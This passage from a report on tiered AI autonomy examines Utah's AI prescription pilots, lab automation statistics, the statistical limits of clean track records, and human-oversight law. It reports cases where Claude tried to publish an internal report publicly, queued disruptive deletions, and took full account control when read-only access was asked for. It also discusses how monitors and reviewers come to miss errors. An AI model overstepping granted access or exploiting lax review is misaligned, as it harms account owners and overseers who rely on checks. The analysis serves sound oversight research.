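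The audit would also face the same pressure as the reviews it is meant to protect. A failed audit could stop a release the company urgently wants, so managers would have a reason to choose lenient auditors or easy projects. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors, a review board and a ban on punishing individuals for a failed audit, and they consider rules that bind all competing companies the strongest protection. They propose starting with a one-company pilot in which a failed audit would not stop a release. The pilot could show whether the grades are consistent and whether people prepare better, but not whether a company would delay a release after a failed audit.

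## What the evidence predicts for AI systems given autonomy in tiers

Under tiered autonomy, people usually approve everything an AI system does at first, then check less as it builds a track record. Utah's regulators have written such a schedule for AI prescriptions, with numbers for each step. AI laboratories have also given their own systems more freedom in research, but they mostly describe the change afterward.

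### Utah's prescription pilots

In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne creams to adults in Utah. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a fixed list of treatments. It must turn away or refer some patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. The pilot has three stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026).

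| Patients | Minimum length | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | – | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot differently, with one physician at the start and weekly samples at the end, but the state's account matches the company's.

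To move to the next stage, the system needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If a patient is seriously harmed, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to having physicians approve every prescription. The schedule therefore provides for reducing the system's autonomy as well as increasing it, which most of the approval steps in earlier sections did not.

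The schedule has weak points too. The physicians overseeing the pilot include Nolla's own chief medical adviser. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the parties amend the safety protocol if they all sign. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all, since Utah can waive only its own rules.

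An older pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for $4, shows how such a schedule can work. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, found its safeguards meaningful. The state's medical board, however, wanted the pilot halted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

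Doctronic's system has not moved quickly through the stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months a clinician still had to authorise every request. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September. The state also raised the requirement for moving to the next stage from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines.

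The state's approval of each promotion is also a manual step, and the workload is growing. In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, Utah officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals.

### How much research laboratories hand over

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 and was at least a collaborator in over 90%. The terms come from a scale by the research group Epoch AI, on which an AI system leads a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it along the way and approves the result.

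This definition includes human approval but doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. A researcher who studies Claude's experiment for a day and one who glances at the summary both count as approving it. The 26% figure therefore measures how much work Anthropic has handed over, and it would stay the same if people stopped reading the results.

Google DeepMind published a different measure in October 2026. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that AI made 91.3% of the company's code changes by September. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people still set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote parts of the code.

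The 88.1% measures how often people steer the AI, which can differ from how often they check its work. It includes someone who gives five instructions and merges the result unread, but not someone who gives one clear instruction and then reads every line. The figure is good evidence that DeepMind's engineers were still involved in most changes, but weak evidence that they would notice a bad one.

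Laboratories are also letting AI make decisions about things other than code. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

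Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described where this may lead in a scale of AI adoption. He placed Anthropic on step 3, where automated reviewers check the agents' work and people deal only with exceptions, and said it was pushing towards step 4. At that step Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Bodkin and colleagues, who summarise the scale, point out that neither step includes a check that anyone understands the work. Utah's schedule at least states its conditions in advance, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bodkin and colleagues, publish figures on automation but have not said what level would make them slow down.

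### What a clean record can prove

Promoting a system on its record is safe only if the record is reliable. Suppose every case has the same probability *p* of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

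After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%, or 1 case in 167.

This assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share *c*, the recorded failure rate is *cp*, and the upper bound rises to about 3/(*cn*).

| Share of failures that reviewers catch | Upper bound after 100 clean cases | Upper bound after 500 clean cases |
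|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 13.6% | 22% | 4.4% |

The last row uses the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Reviewers that weak would need about 3,700 clean cases to support the 0.6% bound that perfect reviewers reach after 500. They would also often promote a bad system. A system that fails in 1 case out of 20 has about a 50% chance of getting through 100 cases without these reviewers recording a failure, compared with 0.6% if they caught every failure. Weak review therefore makes a system's record look safer than it is, and an organisation that relies on that record may then weaken review further.

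Utah's physicians should do much better than the testers. They have relevant training, they know that real patients will use the creams, and two of them read each prescription. If each independently caught 70% of bad prescriptions, together they would catch 91%. But both physicians review the AI's suggestion, and they may well miss the same errors. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

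The 95% agreement target is a more serious problem, because a physician who approves everything without reading agrees with the AI 100% of the time. The AI is therefore promoted most easily when its reviewers are least careful. Even with careful reviewers, 5 disagreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. The State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is much more reassuring if the clinicians made their own decisions before seeing the AI's. Planting a few wrong prescriptions among the cases would show whether the physicians were still reading them.

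The formula also shows why the change to Doctronic's promotion rule helped. Under the old rule, 250 clean prescriptions could have included only 10 for, say, asthma. The upper bound would have been about 1.2% for prescriptions overall but about 26% for asthma alone. Requiring 250 clean prescriptions in each group lowers every group's bound to about 1.2%.

Later sampling adds evidence slowly. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reviewed 100, a month with no errors found would support an upper bound of only 3% on the error rate, the same as the first 100 patients did. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with harm that patients notice, but someone whose cream doesn't work may stop using it without reporting the problem.

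These bounds apply to one version of a system treating one kind of patient. If the company replaces the AI model after 500 cases, the old record is still a useful guide, but it no longer supports the 0.6% figure.

### Five predictions

The predictions below cover roughly the next two years and apply to organisations that sort AI agents' actions into tiers while the amount of agent work grows. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely the prediction is to hold for most of these organisations.

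| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of action move to lighter checks than to stricter ones | 90% | Dated permission settings that show at least as many moves to stricter checks |
| Exceptions become a routine way of working | 75% | Logs in which exempt actions stay a small, steady share and most exemptions end on time |
| People keep approving frequent, similar requests after they have stopped examining them | 80% | Reviewers who still catch most planted errors after a year of heavy use |
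| AI systems do most of the checking | 95% | Records showing that people examine most of the agents' actions that get any check |
| Most tightening follows accidents | 65% | Dated rule changes showing that most tightening came from tests or planned reviews |

**Lighter checks.** Queueing theory gives one reason to expect more actions to move to lighter checks when work grows faster than the number of reviewers. Meta has already loosened its risk threshold for automatic approval, and Anthropic has made its classifier the default. Companies also have a commercial reason to lighten checks. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although the most productive developers may have switched first. Moving an action to a lighter check can reflect calibrated trust, so it doesn't necessarily reduce safety. Some actions will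 move to stricter checks. Anthropic has put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user has asked for.

**Temporary exceptions may become routine.** For more than two years, Citigroup kept a price threshold meant for the early pandemic. In the German survey of machine guards, workers who had disabled a guard for one task usually left it disabled for normal running. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Confidence in this prediction is lower because many organisations do keep exceptions rare. Emergency changes were a small share of all changes across the British financial firms. An AI agent's exemptions are also easier to end automatically than a habit on a factory floor.

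The strongest evidence for the prediction that reviewers will approve AI actions without scrutiny comes from the experiments on rare targets. The code review records are more mixed, because the code may have improved. Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help became worse at reading and debugging code. Utah has made one form of approval permanent, since every AI-issued prescription carries a licensed physician's name even when no physician has seen it. The name gives patients someone to hold responsible, but a pharmacist could easily take it to mean that a physician had checked the prescription.

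The 80% figure applies only to small, frequent requests. For occasional large decisions, such as approving a plan, 40% would be more reasonable, because Claude Code's users still often reject plans. Even frequent checks can keep working if someone maintains them, as with airport screeners, who regularly see planted images and get immediate feedback.

Several companies already use AI to check AI output, so the main uncertainty is how far this will go. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who writes as "roon", saying that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first one produced. Roon adds that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, reports barely looking at raw code any more. Two people's remarks can't show how common this is, but they are consistent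 with the trend in the company records.

Companies sometimes tighten controls after an accident. Uber put a second person back in its test cars after the death in Tempe, and CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages after its outage. Regulators had warned Citigroup for three years before its $444 billion mistake. But accident reports exaggerate how often tightening happens this way, because they describe changes that followed accidents. Utah, by contrast, tightened Doctronic's promotion rule even though the state had reported no serious safety incident in the pilot's early months. An accident also doesn't guarantee a proportionate response. After the overdose in Hamilton, the Therac-25's manufacturer limited the use of the one-key restart but didn't remove it.

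### Reasons the past may be a poor guide

Most of the evidence behind these predictions comes from people checking either other people's work or fairly simple machines. AI systems differ in ways that could make the predictions wrong, or could mean that approval steps weaken as predicted without causing harm.

AI systems can improve much faster than a press or a trading desk. If a new model makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes as the old one, a company can check its work much less carefully and let through about the same amount of harm. Some agents' code changes already have lower revert rates than people's. On this view, much of the apparent weakening of approval steps is people adjusting, perhaps a little late, to better systems.

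Software checkers also don't get bored, so their catch rate need not fall over a long session. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. In another, it had queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. A tired person could have approved any of these. However, Anthropic sells auto mode and chose the examples, which don't show how many similar actions got through.

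The most important difference may be that software can log an agent's actions and replay them. An engineer can run a new checker on 10,000 old cases overnight, including every known failure, and measure what share of the failures it catches before anyone relies on it. A hospital can't test a radiologist this way on last year's scans, because the radiologist may remember them. Organisations that use this ability could notice a weakening check within days, whereas Citigroup took months to find that its duplicate-order check was off.

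These are good reasons to expect automated checks to fail differently from human ones, but the speed and volume of agents' actions limit how much harm the checks can prevent. Replaying a log shows what went wrong, but it can't undo the leak of a password. A higher volume of actions can also cancel out an improvement in a model's safety. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, and the checker misses 11% of the dangerous ones. About 11 get through each day. If the next model is half as likely to do something dangerous but people use it for ten times as many actions, about 55 get through each day.

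Errors that the agent and its checker share are harder to deal with because they can be missing from the record. If a checker cannot recognise a kind of failure, no number of clean cases puts an upper bound on how often it happens. Replaying old cases doesn't help unless someone has already identified the failure another way. Two copies of the same model are particularly likely to share such blind spots.

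People also still decide how strict an automated checker should be. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier, for example, greatly reduced false alarms but increased misses. Developers notice a false alarm immediately but may never learn of a miss, so whoever sets the threshold will mostly face pressure to loosen it. The classifier won't habituate, but managers can drift in the way Rasmussen described, through a series of small, sensible adjustments.

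The differences therefore weaken the prediction that checks will catch less overall, more than they weaken any of the five predictions about what people will do. An organisation that measures its automated checker against independently found failures could end up safer than it was with human approval, but without that measurement it couldn't tell whether it was safer.

### Laws that require a human overseer

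Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) keeps people in the process by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This category includes many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, but excludes most coding assistants. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify how well an overseer has to understand the system.

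As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules to most listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. There is no long record of enforcement yet, so both sides of the dispute rely on evidence from elsewhere.

Ben Green, the best-known critic of such laws, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people are unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies do harm because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame the overseer when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works.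 The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Defenders of human oversight mostly accept that overseers are unreliable and argue for better oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, for example by limiting their terms and having them decide in groups. Sterz and colleagues write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. On this account, a reviewer with nine minutes and no knowledge of the system isn't exercising oversight, so that reviewer's failure isn't evidence against human oversight.

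That defence is reasonable, but it makes compliance hard to judge, because a company can easily show an inspector a named overseer and a stop button. Some of Article 14's measures also have weak experimental support. The article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment, teaching students about that bias reduced only one of the two types of error. Working in pairs made no significant difference, although the Act's two-person rule requires each person to confirm separately, which should work better than sharing a task.

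The case for human review is stronger when the review follows a complaint. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs someone with the authority to reverse the refusal, whether or not that person would catch many errors in a routine check. Errors are also probably much more common among contested decisions than among all decisions, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. Green's criticism applies mainly to laws that rely on someone monitoring a stream of mostly correct outputs.

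Green's alternative would face similar pressure. An agency board that must approve every algorithm could end up like the change advisory boards that rejected nothing all year, especially if proposals arrive as quickly as they have in Utah. His demand for evidence is still the most useful part of the proposal, and it is compatible with human oversight. A law could require companies to plant errors in overseers' normal work and report the share caught. A company whose overseers caught 14% of the planted errors would then have to add another safeguard or narrow what the system may do.
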